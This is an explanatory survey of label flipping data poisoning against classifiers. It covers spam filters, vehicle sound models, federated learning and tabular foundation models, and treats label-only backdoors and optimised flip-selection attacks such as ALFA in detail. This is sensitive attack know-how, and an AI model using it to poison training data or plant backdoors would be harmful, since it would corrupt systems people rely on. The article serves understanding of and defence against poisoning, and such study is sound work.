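# Label flipping attacks on supervised classifiers and why aggregate accuracy hides the damage

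## What a label flipping attack is

A label flipping attack changes the labels (the recorded classes) of some of a classifier's training examples but leaves the examples themselves unchanged. A spam filter, for instance, learns from old emails marked "spam" or "legitimate". Someone who gets enough spam marked as legitimate can teach the filter to let similar spam through. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies label flipping as data poisoning, in which an adversary controls part of the training data. According to its glossary, the adversary in label flipping "is restricted to changing the training labels".

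An attacker can still damage a classifier by changing only its training labels. Many developers get these labels from people and programs they do not control. If all the flipped labels belong to one class, the classifier can fail on that class while its overall accuracy hardly changes.

### How a classifier learns, and how developers test it

A classifier is a program that assigns each item to one of a fixed set of classes. In supervised learning, developers train it on a set of examples. Each example has features, the measurable properties that the program works from (such as the words of an email or the sender's address), and a label, the class that a person or another program recorded for it. The training algorithm compares the classifier's prediction for each example with the label and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce mismatches. It cannot check whether a label is correct,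 so if a spam message is labeled "legitimate", the algorithm counts a prediction of spam as an error and makes that prediction less likely.

A classifier can do well on its training examples simply by memorising them, so developers hold some labelled examples back and test on those. They lay out the results in a confusion matrix, a table that counts, for each true class, how often the classifier predicted each class. Suppose that a spam filter faces 1,000 held-out emails, of which 100 are spam:

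| True class | Predicted spam | Predicted legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 18 | 882 | 900 |

Overall accuracy is the fraction of all test examples that the classifier gets right, which here is (90 + 882) / 1,000, or 97.2%. Class recall (R) is the same fraction computed within a single class. It is 90 / 100, or 90%, for spam and 882 / 900, or 98%, for legitimate mail. Precision is the fraction of messages flagged as spam that are spam, which is 90 / 108, or 83.3%. The false alarm rate is the fraction of legitimate messages that the filter flags, which is 18 / 900, or 2%. The same 18 mistakes make up one sixth of the flagged messages but only one fiftieth of the legitimate ones, so the filter looks worse by precision than by false alarm rate. The class share (π) of spam, its fraction of the test examples, is 10%.

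Most filters score each item and flag those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more spam but raises more false alarms, so a recall figure means little without the false alarm rate. Security researchers therefore often report the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate, meaning the recall on malicious items when the threshold flags a stated share of benign ones.

All these figures are valid only if the test labels are correct. If the test set also contains labels the attacker flipped, the classifier's wrong predictions count as correct when they match those labels. A trusted test set avoids this because its labels come from a source independent of the one that labelled the training data.

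### Counting the flips

A label flip changes the recorded class of a training example but not its features. The effect on training is the same whether the attacker overwrites a correct label or supplies a wrong one from the start. The source class is the true class of the flipped examples, and the target class is the wrong class assigned to them. In the spam case, spam is the source class and legitimate mail is the target class.

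There are two natural ways to say how many labels an attacker flipped, and they can give very different impressions of the same attack. The dataset flip rate divides the flips by the size of the whole training set. The within-class flip rate (ρ) divides them by the number of training examples in the source class. When every flip comes from one source class, the two are linked:

dataset flip rate = ρ × (source class's share of the training set)

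So the rarer the source class, the further a given number of flips goes. Take a training set of 100,000 examples and an attacker who flips 1,000 labels, a dataset flip rate of 1% in every row:

| Source class's share of training set | Examples in source class | Within-class flip rate (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 2% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 100% |

Real datasets are often this lopsided. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a neural network to recognise vehicles, using a collection of about 9,600 sound recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84% of the clips and trucks under 3%. Dahme relabelled 48 truck clips as cars and reported a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but the training data held only about 182 truck clips, so ρ was about 26%. The 0.5% also slightly understates the dataset flip rate, because it is a share of all the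 clips, including those held out for testing. If Dahme held out the same proportion of every class, the training set had about 6,700 clips and the dataset flip rate was about 0.7%.

Dahme reports an attack success rate of 95.7%, meaning that the poisoned network classed that share of the test trucks as cars, the label the attacker wanted. The paper's rates are safer to rely on than its counts, because it reports 192 flipped truck labels in its heaviest attack but only 182 truck labels available to flip.

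### What the attacker wants to break

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of damage from a poisoning attack. Target damage is the loss of accuracy on the items the attacker cares about. Collateral damage is the loss of accuracy on everything else, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden keeps it small.

In an availability attack, the attacker wants the classifier to do badly on all items, so that people stop using it. Random label flips serve this aim, but according to NIST's taxonomy they may have to make up a large percentage of the data. Standard performance measures usually reveal an availability attack, according to Vassilev and colleagues, because it has to degrade them to succeed. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested label flipping at poisoning rates from 5% to 20%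 on two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Two simple linear classifiers visibly lost accuracy, and an average of their per-class scores fell too, which suggests that the damage was spread across the classes. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 percentage points of accuracy, even at the highest rate.

Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021) distinguish between random and specific label flips in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*. Random flips are meant to lower accuracy for every class, while specific flips are meant to make the classifier get one class wrong without significantly lowering overall accuracy. In the terms of Jagielski and colleagues, harm to the source class is target damage, and any harm to the other classes is collateral damage.

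An attacker may also target only a subpopulation, which is a group of similar examples within a class, such as one malware family among all malware. The attacker wants that group misclassified while the rest of the class is still classified correctly. Jagielski and colleagues place such attacks between availability attacks and attacks on a small fixed set of items. They assume an outsider who cannot edit existing records, so in their experiments the attacker adds mislabeled points to the training set. They call this label flipping too, although it enlarges the training set.

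The narrowest attacks aim to get one particular item misclassified, such as a single program that must get past a scanner. This is easy for an attacker who controls labels. According to NIST, inserting several poisoned samples with the desired label is enough, so most research on such attacks assumes that the attacker has no control over labels.

Researchers use the word "targeted" in two ways. In NIST's taxonomy, a targeted poisoning attack changes the prediction on a small number of chosen samples. In work on label flipping, it often means an attack on a whole class. *GShield* (2025), for example, defines targeted label flipping as an attempt to make the model misclassify items from a source class as a target class without significantly degrading overall performance. Designers who say they tested a defence against "targeted" attacks may mean either kind.

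### Labels, features and triggers

Label flipping is one of several ways to poison training data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu et al., 2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker alters the labels, the inputs, or both.

Attacks that alter only the inputs are called clean-label poisoning. They suit an attacker who can submit examples but cannot choose the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform, but an outside process, such as antivirus signatures, labels it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an adversary with this kind of access to 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless. Their adversary sent spam filled with words that are common in legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate mail. Checking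 the labels would not have revealed the attack, because the messages were correctly labeled as spam.

Backdoor attacks usually alter both the training inputs and their labels. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, to some training images and relabels them, so that the classifier learns to associate the trigger with the target class. The classifier then behaves normally until the attacker presents an item with the trigger. Ordinary label flipping needs no trigger, so the classifier may misclassify any truck, or any message of a certain kind, without the attacker altering it.

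Label flipping and backdoor attacks can overlap, because an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing labels alone. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) did this in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They flipped 1,000 labels, 2% of the total, using optimisation to choose the flips, and left every training image unchanged. The trained classifier then gave the attacker's chosen class to 99.4% of test images with the backdoor's trigger, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.8 points.

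Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack with 1,500 flips and a faint wave pattern as the trigger, and it worked on 99.7% of triggered images. With a small corner patch as the trigger, they reached only 32.4%, compared with the 99.9% that Jha and colleagues had published, so success depends on more than the number of flips. The flips also aren't limited to a single source and target class. In an attack meant to turn trucks into deer, 1,297 of the 1,500 flips were applied to trucks, and 1,209 flips changed the label to "deer". An attack can be both label flipping, which describes what the attacker changes, and a backdoor, which describes what the attacker gains.

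### Who can change a label

Paid annotators are the clearest case. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, labelled the more than 14 million images in ImageNet, a well-known image collection. Jha and colleagues point out that these workers are anonymous and that even honest ones make many mistakes, so a colluding group can hide its false labels among the errors.

Programs also label data. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes a spam model that learns from message headers, using the verdicts of the company's existing anti-spam engine as labels. Malware researchers commonly take their labels from antivirus products. In knowledge distillation, developers train a new model on the predictions of an older "teacher" model, so the teacher's supplier also provides the labels. In each case, any bias in the labelling program passes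 into the training set.

Insiders may be able to change labels directly. Dahme considers an attacker with write access to any unprotected stage of the training process, such as a compromised annotation vendor or a malicious employee. In Dahme's project, the labels were stored in plain spreadsheet files, so flipping a label meant editing one cell.

Federated learning gives outsiders control over labels by design. Many participants train a shared model, each on their own data, and send only model updates to a central server, so the server never sees the labels. In the attack that *GShield* describes, a malicious participant relabels every local example of the source class as the target class, trains on the result and sends the update. ρ is 100% in that participant's data, but across all participants it equals the fraction of source class examples that the attackers hold. Because the training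 procedure is unchanged, the updates may look ordinary. *AntiFLipper* (2025) notes that they can be of normal size, which limits the use of defences that restrict unusually large updates.

Finally, users create labels whenever a service learns from their reports, and attackers have targeted such services in practice. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked at Google, described how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam". He counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The reports left the messages unchanged and altered only the class that users appeared to give them, to try to shift the filter's boundary between spam and legitimate mail. He did not publish the number of false reports or how far the filter shifted, so the case is good evidence that attackers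 try this against a working system, but only weak evidence of how well it works. NIST's taxonomy differs from Bursztein's first-hand account. It dates large campaigns against the Gmail filter to about 2016 and describes the attackers as sending millions of emails to poison it.

Spammers targeted other mail providers before Gmail. In 2010, Microsoft sued a spammer believed to have opened Hotmail accounts to mark his own messages as "not spam" (Virus Bulletin, 2010). *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of such votes at a large web mail provider. It found that spammers were using bots to vote from hijacked accounts so that the IP addresses behind the spam could keep sending for longer. Its detection method flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

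## How wrong labels change a classifier's decisions

A training algorithm treats the recorded labels as correct, so flipped labels change the proportions it learns from. Suppose a spam filter cannot distinguish between 100 emails because they share the same words and the same kind of sender. If 80 of them are spam, the filter makes the fewest errors by flagging them all. An attacker then relabels 40% of all spam as legitimate, including 32 of the 80 spam emails in this group. The group now has 48 emails labeled spam and 52 labeled legitimate, so a filter that follows the majority label no longer flags any of them, even though the attacker changed fewer than half of the spam labels.

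### The threshold with two classes

Let η be the probability that an item with given features truly belongs to the source class (0.8 for the emails above). The Bayes classifier is an ideal classifier that uses the true value of η for every combination of features and predicts the more probable class, which with two classes is the source class wherever η is above 1/2. No other classifier makes fewer errors on average.

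Suppose that the attacker flips a fraction ρ of the source class's labels at random and leaves the target class's labels alone. An item then carries the source label only if it belongs to the source class and escapes the flip:

chance of carrying the source label = (1 − ρ)η

A classifier that learns these altered proportions perfectly will predict the source class only where this chance exceeds 1/2, which means only where

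η > 1 / (2(1 − ρ))

This is a special case of a result that Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). In their setting, labels flip at a rate ρ in one class and ρ′ in the other, with ρ + ρ′ < 1. The threshold is then (1/2 − ρ′) / (1 − ρ − ρ′), which equals 1/2 when the two rates are equal. Flipping 30% of the labels in each class therefore leaves the ideal decision unchanged, while flipping 30% in only one class changes it.

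In terms of odds, the filter keeps flagging a group of similar emails only if the group contains more than 1 / (1 − 2ρ) spam messages for every legitimate one.

| Within-class flip rate (ρ) | η must exceed | Spam needed per legitimate message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | more than 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | more than 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | more than 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | no amount is enough |

At a flip rate of ρ = 0.5, even an item that certainly belongs to the source class has only a 50% chance of carrying the right label. Above that rate, the ideal classifier never predicts the source class.

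The formula does not include the dataset flip rate, so the same rate can raise the threshold by different amounts. Flipping 1% of all training labels raises the threshold from 0.50 to only 0.51 if the source class makes up half of the training set, but to 1 if the source class makes up 2%.

### Why separated classes hold out longer

When the threshold rises, the classifier stops assigning an item to the source class only if the item's η lies between 1/2 and the new threshold. Few items fall in this range when the classes are easy to tell apart.

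To see the difference, suppose that a single feature follows a bell curve (normal distribution) with the same spread in each class, and that the classes are equally common. If the centres of the two curves are d standard deviations apart, the ideal classifier's recall on the source class is Φ(d/2 − ln(1/(1 − 2ρ))/d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The classes barely overlap at d = 4 and overlap heavily at d = 1.

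| ρ | Source class recall, d = 4 | Source class recall, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| 0.1 | 97.4% | 60.9% |
| 0.3 | 96.2% | 33.9% |
| 0.45 | 92.3% | 3.6% |
| 0.49 | 84.7% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

The overlapping class loses half of its recall by ρ = 0.3. The well-separated class loses only 1.5 points by then, but its recall collapses just below ρ = 0.5. A developer who tries a few modest flip rates on an easy problem could therefore conclude that the classifier is safe when a somewhat higher rate would make its recall collapse.

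Rare classes are more vulnerable, because an item's features must point strongly to a rare class before η reaches even 1/2. But the formula does not fully account for Dahme's results with the truck recordings. There ρ was about 26%, which puts the threshold at 0.68, but the poisoned network classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars. An ideal classifier would misclassify that many only if nearly all the trucks were hard to tell from cars. If they weren't, the network must have departed from the ideal.

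### What more data can and cannot repair

Collecting more examples from the same poisoned source does not bring the threshold back down. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measured how much information the noisy labels still carry about an item's true class, which they call relative signal strength. With two classes, it is the noisy probability's distance from 1/2 divided by the true probability's distance from 1/2, or zero if the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of 1/2. At ρ = 0.3, an item with a true probability of η = 1 has a strength of (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. An item with η = 0.8 has a strength of 0.2, and one with η = 0.7 has a strength of 0.

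Zhu and colleagues proved that no method using only the noisy labels can guarantee a good result where the signal is gone, however much data it has. Where the signal is weak but present, the method needs more examples. Their bound on the extra error grows in proportion to 1/strength and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. With perfectly separated classes and ρ = 0.3, a learner would need about six times as much data for the same guarantee as with clean labels.

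Zhu and colleagues also proved that simply ignoring the noise is close to the best that any method can do in the worst case. Their result allows for flips that depend on the features in unknown ways, which an attacker has every reason to create. Natarajan and colleagues repair the decision by moving the cutoff, but this works only if the flips are random within each class and the developer knows or can estimate ρ. Under those conditions, an item with η = 1/2 has a (1 − ρ)/2 chance of carrying the source label, so the developer can compare the noisy probability with (1 − ρ)/2 instead of 1/2. At ρ = 0.3, the right cutoff is 0.35.

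Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues showed in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) that random flips within a class lower every item's probability without changing the order of the items. The repair is possible because the order is preserved, which is also why scores that measure only ranking can stay the same during an attack.

### Even flips and one-way flips among many classes

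With more than two classes, it matters a great deal where the flipped labels go. Suppose that there are K classes and that someone replaces a fraction ε of all labels, each time choosing at random among the K − 1 wrong classes. If an item belongs to class k with probability η_k, its chance of carrying the label k becomes

ε/(K − 1) + (1 − εK/(K − 1)) η_k

Because the same formula applies to every class, the most probable class stays the most probable after the flips as long as the factor in front of η_k is positive, so the ideal decision does not change. The factor is positive for any ε below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. At ε = 60%, for example, a clear picture of a "7" keeps its correct label 40% of the time, while each of the nine wrong labels appears 6.7% of the time.

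An attacker does much more damage by flipping every label to the same class than by spreading the flips across classes. If the attacker relabels a fraction ρ of class A as class B, the chance of label A falls to (1 − ρ)η_A and the chance of label B rises to η_B + ρη_A. The ideal classifier then prefers A to B only where (1 − 2ρ)η_A is greater than η_B. This is the same condition as in the two-class case, so having eight other classes in the dataset does not protect class A.

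For cases between these extremes, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) showed in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that the tipping point is s/(s + 1) when the flips from each class spread evenly over s wrong classes. That is 50% for one wrong class, 67% for two and 90% for nine. In a collection with 1,000 classes, such as the standard version of ImageNet, the tipping point is 99.9% if the flips spread evenly over all 999 wrong classes.

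They checked the theory with a small neural network on artificial data with two features, up to ten classes and 100 training examples per class. They raised the flip rate in steps of ten percentage points and trained the network five times at each step. Accuracy on correctly labelled test data stayed high until about the predicted tipping point, then fell steeply. When all the flipped labels from each class went to one specific wrong class, the tipping point was a flip rate of 50%, regardless of the number of classes.

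### Linear models shift one boundary for everyone

Real classifiers learn from limited data and can draw only certain shapes of boundary, so flipped labels can cause errors in them well before they would change the ideal classifier's decisions. Linear models, such as logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM), give each feature a weight, add up the weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff. With two classes, this produces a single straight boundary. A flipped label anywhere changes the weights, and the weights apply to every item, so a linear model can begin to misclassify items that look nothing like the flipped ones.

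The loss function, the penalty that training tries to minimise, can increase the effect of wrong labels. In logistic regression, this penalty grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a class other than the recorded one. An obvious spam message marked "legitimate" therefore incurs a large penalty and strongly affects the weights.

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, identified losses that avoid the problem. For these losses, the penalties for all K possible labels add up to the same constant whatever the prediction. If the flip rate is below (K − 1)/K, the average penalty on evenly flipped labels is then a constant plus a positive multiple of the average penalty on the true labels, so the same classifier minimises both. A count of errors meets the condition, as does mean absolute error, which is bounded. Cross-entropy,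 the usual loss for logistic regression and neural networks, does not meet it.

Ghosh and colleagues needed stricter conditions for flips that depend on the class. Each item's true label must remain more common than any single wrong label, and some classifier must achieve zero loss on the clean data. The second condition fails when classes overlap, which agrees with the two-class calculation, where overlap made a class vulnerable to flip rates far below one half.

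### Random flips on digits and clothing

The experiments in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* show how far real learners can fall short of the ideal. The experimenters took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of MNIST (digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), which both have ten classes. They picked training labels at random and replaced each with a random wrong class, but left the test labels correct.

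| Images | Model | Clean accuracy | Points lost at 5% flips | At 10% | At 20% | Macro-F1 points lost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 | 7.16 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 | 4.92 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 | 4.94 |
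| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 | 6.16 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

With ten classes, evenly spread flips don't change the ideal decision until they reach 90% of labels, so none of these attacks would have affected an ideal classifier. The linear models still lost about 2 to 7 points. Overfitting probably contributed. Each model had 784 pixel weights per class and only about 800 training images per class, so it could fit the wrong labels.

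Macro-F1 is the average of each class's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. In every test, the drop in macro-F1 was within about 0.2 points of the drop in accuracy, so the damage from evenly spread flips was visible in both scores. That damage was probably broad, because the experimenters chose which labels to flip without regard to class. The similar drops don't prove that every class was affected equally. When classes are about the same size, overall accuracy is roughly the average of the class recalls, so a single failing class would lower both scores together.

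The random forest's smaller loss at 20% than at 5% on Fashion-MNIST is probably due to chance, because the experimenters used a single random seed and 0.2 points is only four test images. The gap between the forest and the linear models is much larger and appears on both datasets.

### Neighbours, trees and forests fail locally

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new item the majority label among the k most similar training examples. Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016) proved in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels* that with enough data and a large enough k, flips add errors only where they reverse the local majority, which happens for items with η between 1/2 and the raised threshold. More data does not correct these errors. Reeve and Kabán (2019) point out in *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* that the standard k-nearest-neighbour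 method does not in general converge to the best possible classifier when the flip rates differ between classes.

With k = 1, the classifier copies the label of the nearest training point, even when that label is wrong. If the classes are well separated and ρ is 0.3, it misses about 30% of the source class. If the flips are also independent, a binomial calculation shows that using 5 neighbours reduces this to 16%, and using 15 reduces it to 5%. But at ρ = 0.45, even 15 neighbours miss 35%. With a limited number of neighbours, the miss rate thus rises gradually, starting well before ρ reaches one half, whereas the ideal classifier's miss rate jumps at one half.

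A decision tree divides the training examples into groups by testing their features, and it predicts the majority label in each group. If it keeps dividing until each group holds one example, it copies flipped labels just as a single neighbour does. Each tree in a random forest learns from a different random sample of the data, so a lone flipped example affects only some of the votes. This probably explains the forest's small losses on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Voting helps much less where most of the labels in a region are wrong, because most of the trees then learn the same mistake.

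### Large networks can memorise the flips

Large neural networks can bend their decision boundaries around individual examples, so they can fit their training data almost perfectly, wrong labels included. According to Zhao and colleagues, deep networks have enough capacity to memorise poisoned examples without losing much performance on benign ones. A memorised flip does little harm if the examples around it are correctly labelled. If many flipped examples share features, however, the network can learn them as a pattern and mislabel new items of the same kind, while still doing well on most test items.

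### Models that read labelled examples at prediction time

Some newer models for tables of data, called tabular foundation models, are trained in advance on many other tables and do not train on the user's labels. The user gives the model a set of labelled rows, called the context, together with the new rows to classify. An attacker who flips labels in the context alters the predictions without changing the model's weights.

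In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on network intrusion detection. They used CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of ordinary network traffic and attacks, and N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from household devices, some of it from botnets. In each trial, they supplied 2,000 labelled rows, half benign and half malicious, relabelled some of the malicious rows as benign, and measured accuracy on 1,000 other rows. They ran five trials per setting.

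| Dataset | Flip rate | TabPFN-2.5 accuracy | TabICL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 5% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 10% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 20% | 98.9% | 88.2% |
| N-BaIoT | 20% | 99.6% | 86.9% |

The meaning of the 20% is not entirely clear. The researchers describe it as a share of the malicious rows, which would make ρ 20%, but in their backdoor experiment they use the same scale for poisoned rows as a share of the whole context, which would make ρ 40%. Because ρ is below one half either way and the classes were nearly separable (all the models scored above 99% on clean data), an ideal classifier would have lost very little. TabPFN-2.5 came close to that and TabICL did not, so models that work similarly can respond very differently to the same flips. TabICL's results also varied a lot between trials, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points on CIC-IDS2017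 at the highest rate.

Nassiri and colleagues reported only overall accuracy for this attack, even though it flipped labels only from malicious to benign. If the test rows were also half malicious and every error was a malicious row classified as benign, TabICL's 88.2% accuracy would mean a recall of only about 76% on malicious traffic.

They also trained XGBoost, a conventional method based on decision trees, on the clean labels as a control. Its accuracy stayed at 99.8% throughout, but because it never saw the flipped labels, this does not show that XGBoost resists label flipping.

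### When the flips cluster

The threshold formula assumes the attacker flips source labels without looking at the features. If the flip rate varies across the feature space, the local rate replaces ρ. Suppose an attacker flips 5% of the source class's labels, all in a group that makes up 8% of the class. The local rate is 62.5%, which is enough to make the classifier assign the whole group to the target class, even if the features leave no doubt about its true class.

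Oyen and colleagues compared several ways of flipping labels in their artificial data. The most damaging was to flip the examples farthest from any class boundary, giving each the label of its next most likely class. This created false boundaries deep inside the true classes and significantly lowered accuracy at flip rates of only 10% and 20%. They conclude that any test that flips labels independently of the features gives too optimistic a picture.

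Backdoors are an extreme case of clustered label flips. A trigger that never occurs in ordinary data creates a region in which every training example has the attacker's label, so the local flip rate is effectively 100%. Resistance to scattered flips gives a model little protection when the wrong labels agree in this way. In the CIC-IDS2017 experiment, Nassiri and colleagues added a trigger to 10 of the 2,000 context rows. TabPFN-2.5 then classified 95.9% of malicious rows with the trigger as benign, and TabICL did so for 99.7%. In the image experiments, the random forest that had barely reacted to random flips gave the attacker's label to at least 99% of images with the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.7 points.

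## How attackers choose which labels to flip

Attackers who flip the same number of labels can do very different amounts of damage, depending on which labels they choose. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, trained a classifier on 100 examples and flipped 20 labels. Flipping randomly chosen labels hardly changed the error rate, but flipping labels chosen by calculation raised it from 3.2% to 32.4%.

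### A problem with two levels

Suppose that an attacker can flip at most B of n training labels. Let z_i be 1 if the attacker flips the label of example i and 0 otherwise. The attacker's problem is then to

maximise H(f_z), subject to z_1 + z_2 + … + z_n ≤ B

Here f_z is the classifier that the developer's training algorithm produces from the altered labels, and H is the attacker's measure of harm, such as the number of errors on correctly labelled test examples. This is called a bilevel problem because it has one optimisation inside another. The attacker searches for the most harmful z, but to measure the harm from each z, the attacker must find the classifier that training would produce by searching for the best fit to the altered labels. The attacker rarely has the developer's test set, so most methods measure harm on the original training data or a separate validation set.

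An attacker cannot feasibly try every combination of labels, because there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and each one requires retraining the classifier. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert started such a search on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month. The attacker usually can't score each label once and flip the B highest-scoring ones either, because every flip changes the classifier and therefore the effect of the next flip.

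Ranking does work in one special case, where each training label adds its own fixed amount to the class scores behind a prediction. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) covers this case. To make a rival class overtake the predicted one with the fewest possible flips, the attacker sorts the labels by how much each flip would narrow the gap between the two scores, then flips them in that order until the gap closes.

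*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) finds the worst set of label flips exactly for support vector machines and very wide neural networks. The method replaces the inner training problem with the equations that its solution must satisfy, leaving a single problem that standard software can solve. That problem grows with the number of labelled examples, so the paper applies the method to networks of linked items in which only a few items have labels. In one small social network, a single flip cut a model's accuracy by 50%. The method is meant for defence, since a prediction is safe if even the worst set of B flips can't change it.

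For larger training sets, attackers have to settle for approximations.

### Flips that need no model

An attacker who flips labels at random doesn't have to search for the most damaging ones. This takes only the training data, as Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) note in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, but usually does little damage per flip. Zhao and colleagues point out that the developer may notice abnormal test errors, but only after paying for the training, so even a crude attack can waste money.

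Source-to-target flipping, which relabels examples of one chosen class as another, also doesn't require a search for which examples to flip. The attacker only has to decide which mistake the classifier should make. Dahme, for instance, randomly chose which truck recordings to relabel. Doubling the flips from 48 to 96 didn't improve the attack, because it already worked on nearly all the test trucks.

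The same method can also have no effect when few labels are flipped. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports an experiment on a small quantum classifier whose training data included 1,134 network attacks. With 5% or 10% of those attacks relabelled as benign, the classifier still caught every attack in the test set. At 15%, or 170 flips, it missed 38.7% of them. The jump is consistent with a threshold, but the rate at which it occurred is uncertain because the clean classifier's accuracy already varied between random starts, with a standard deviation of 8 points.

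### Support vector machines

Researchers developed the first optimised attacks against the support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundary to leave the widest possible margin between two classes. Only the support vectors, which are the examples on or inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, affect where the boundary lies. Lu and colleagues describe an early attack from 2011 that flipped the labels of examples that were not support vectors. A correctly labelled example far from the boundary has no influence on it, but flipping the label is likely to turn the example into a support vector that pulls the boundary towards itself.

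Xiao, Xiao and Eckert replaced the two-level problem with one that they could solve in seconds. Let f be the classifier trained on the original labels and f′ the one trained on the altered labels. Their attack, ALFA, looks for altered labels that minimise

(loss of f′ on the altered labels) − (loss of f on the altered labels)

where both losses include the SVM's usual penalty for complicated boundaries. The altered labels should look badly wrong to the original classifier but easy to fit for the new one. A classifier that fits such labels well has to disagree with the original one on many examples.

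Each z_i must be 0 or 1, which makes even this version hard to solve, so ALFA temporarily allows fractions. It then alternates between two easier problems: training the SVM with the flips fixed, and finding the best fractional flips with the SVM fixed. The solution settles after five to ten rounds, and ALFA flips the labels with the largest fractions. This took about three seconds on 300 examples.

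They compared ALFA with random flips and with two simple rules on ten public datasets, using 200 training examples, half from each class. "Nearest first" flips the examples closest to the boundary, as a careless annotator might, and "furthest first" flips those furthest from it, which are the most obvious. The table gives the share of labels that each method had to flip before the SVM did no better than random guessing. Unlike a linear SVM, one with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel can have a curved boundary.

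| Dataset | SVM | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | Linear | 43.7% | 72.2% | 27.1% | 29.8% |
| a9a | RBF | 31.5% | 74.9% | 18.8% | 12.0% |
| letter | Linear | 40.2% | 82.6% | 17.1% | 18.6% |
| letter | RBF | 31.0% | 84.4% | 14.1% | 10.9% |
| covtype | Linear | 37.0% | 74.4% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| covtype | RBF | 6.6% | 55.8% | 4.3% | 2.2% |

With the RBF kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets. With the linear kernel, furthest first matched or beat it on five of the ten, so an attacker who can tell which examples are obvious may not need optimisation. The very low figures for covtype reflect the classifier's weakness as much as the attack's strength, since randomly flipping 6.6% of the labels was enough to ruin it. Small training sets also exaggerate the danger for the RBF kernel. On a9a, ALFA had to flip 7.7% of the labels in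 a training set of 100 but 14.1% in a set of 300, and real training sets are far larger.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, revised ALFA and compared it with three other approximations:

- One lets the labels themselves take values between the two classes, follows the slope of the SVM's error uphill, and rounds the results to real flips one at a time.
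- Another generates many candidate sets of flips and keeps the one that tilts the boundary furthest from its original angle.
- The last, "correlated clusters", grows groups of flips that do more harm together, testing random additions and discarding the weakest groups.

Each SVM's settings were tuned on clean data before the attack, so this test is fairer than the 2012 one. On five public datasets, all four attacks raised the error rate to nearly 50% by flipping 20% of the labels, while random flips and the two simple rules barely reached 30%. The correlated clusters attack did the most damage overall but took much longer to run. On artificial data with a curved boundary, it raised an RBF SVM's error from 2.5% to 21.75% by flipping 10% of the labels. Furthest first raised it to only 2.9%, so the simple rule that works well on straight boundaries can be nearly useless on curved ones.

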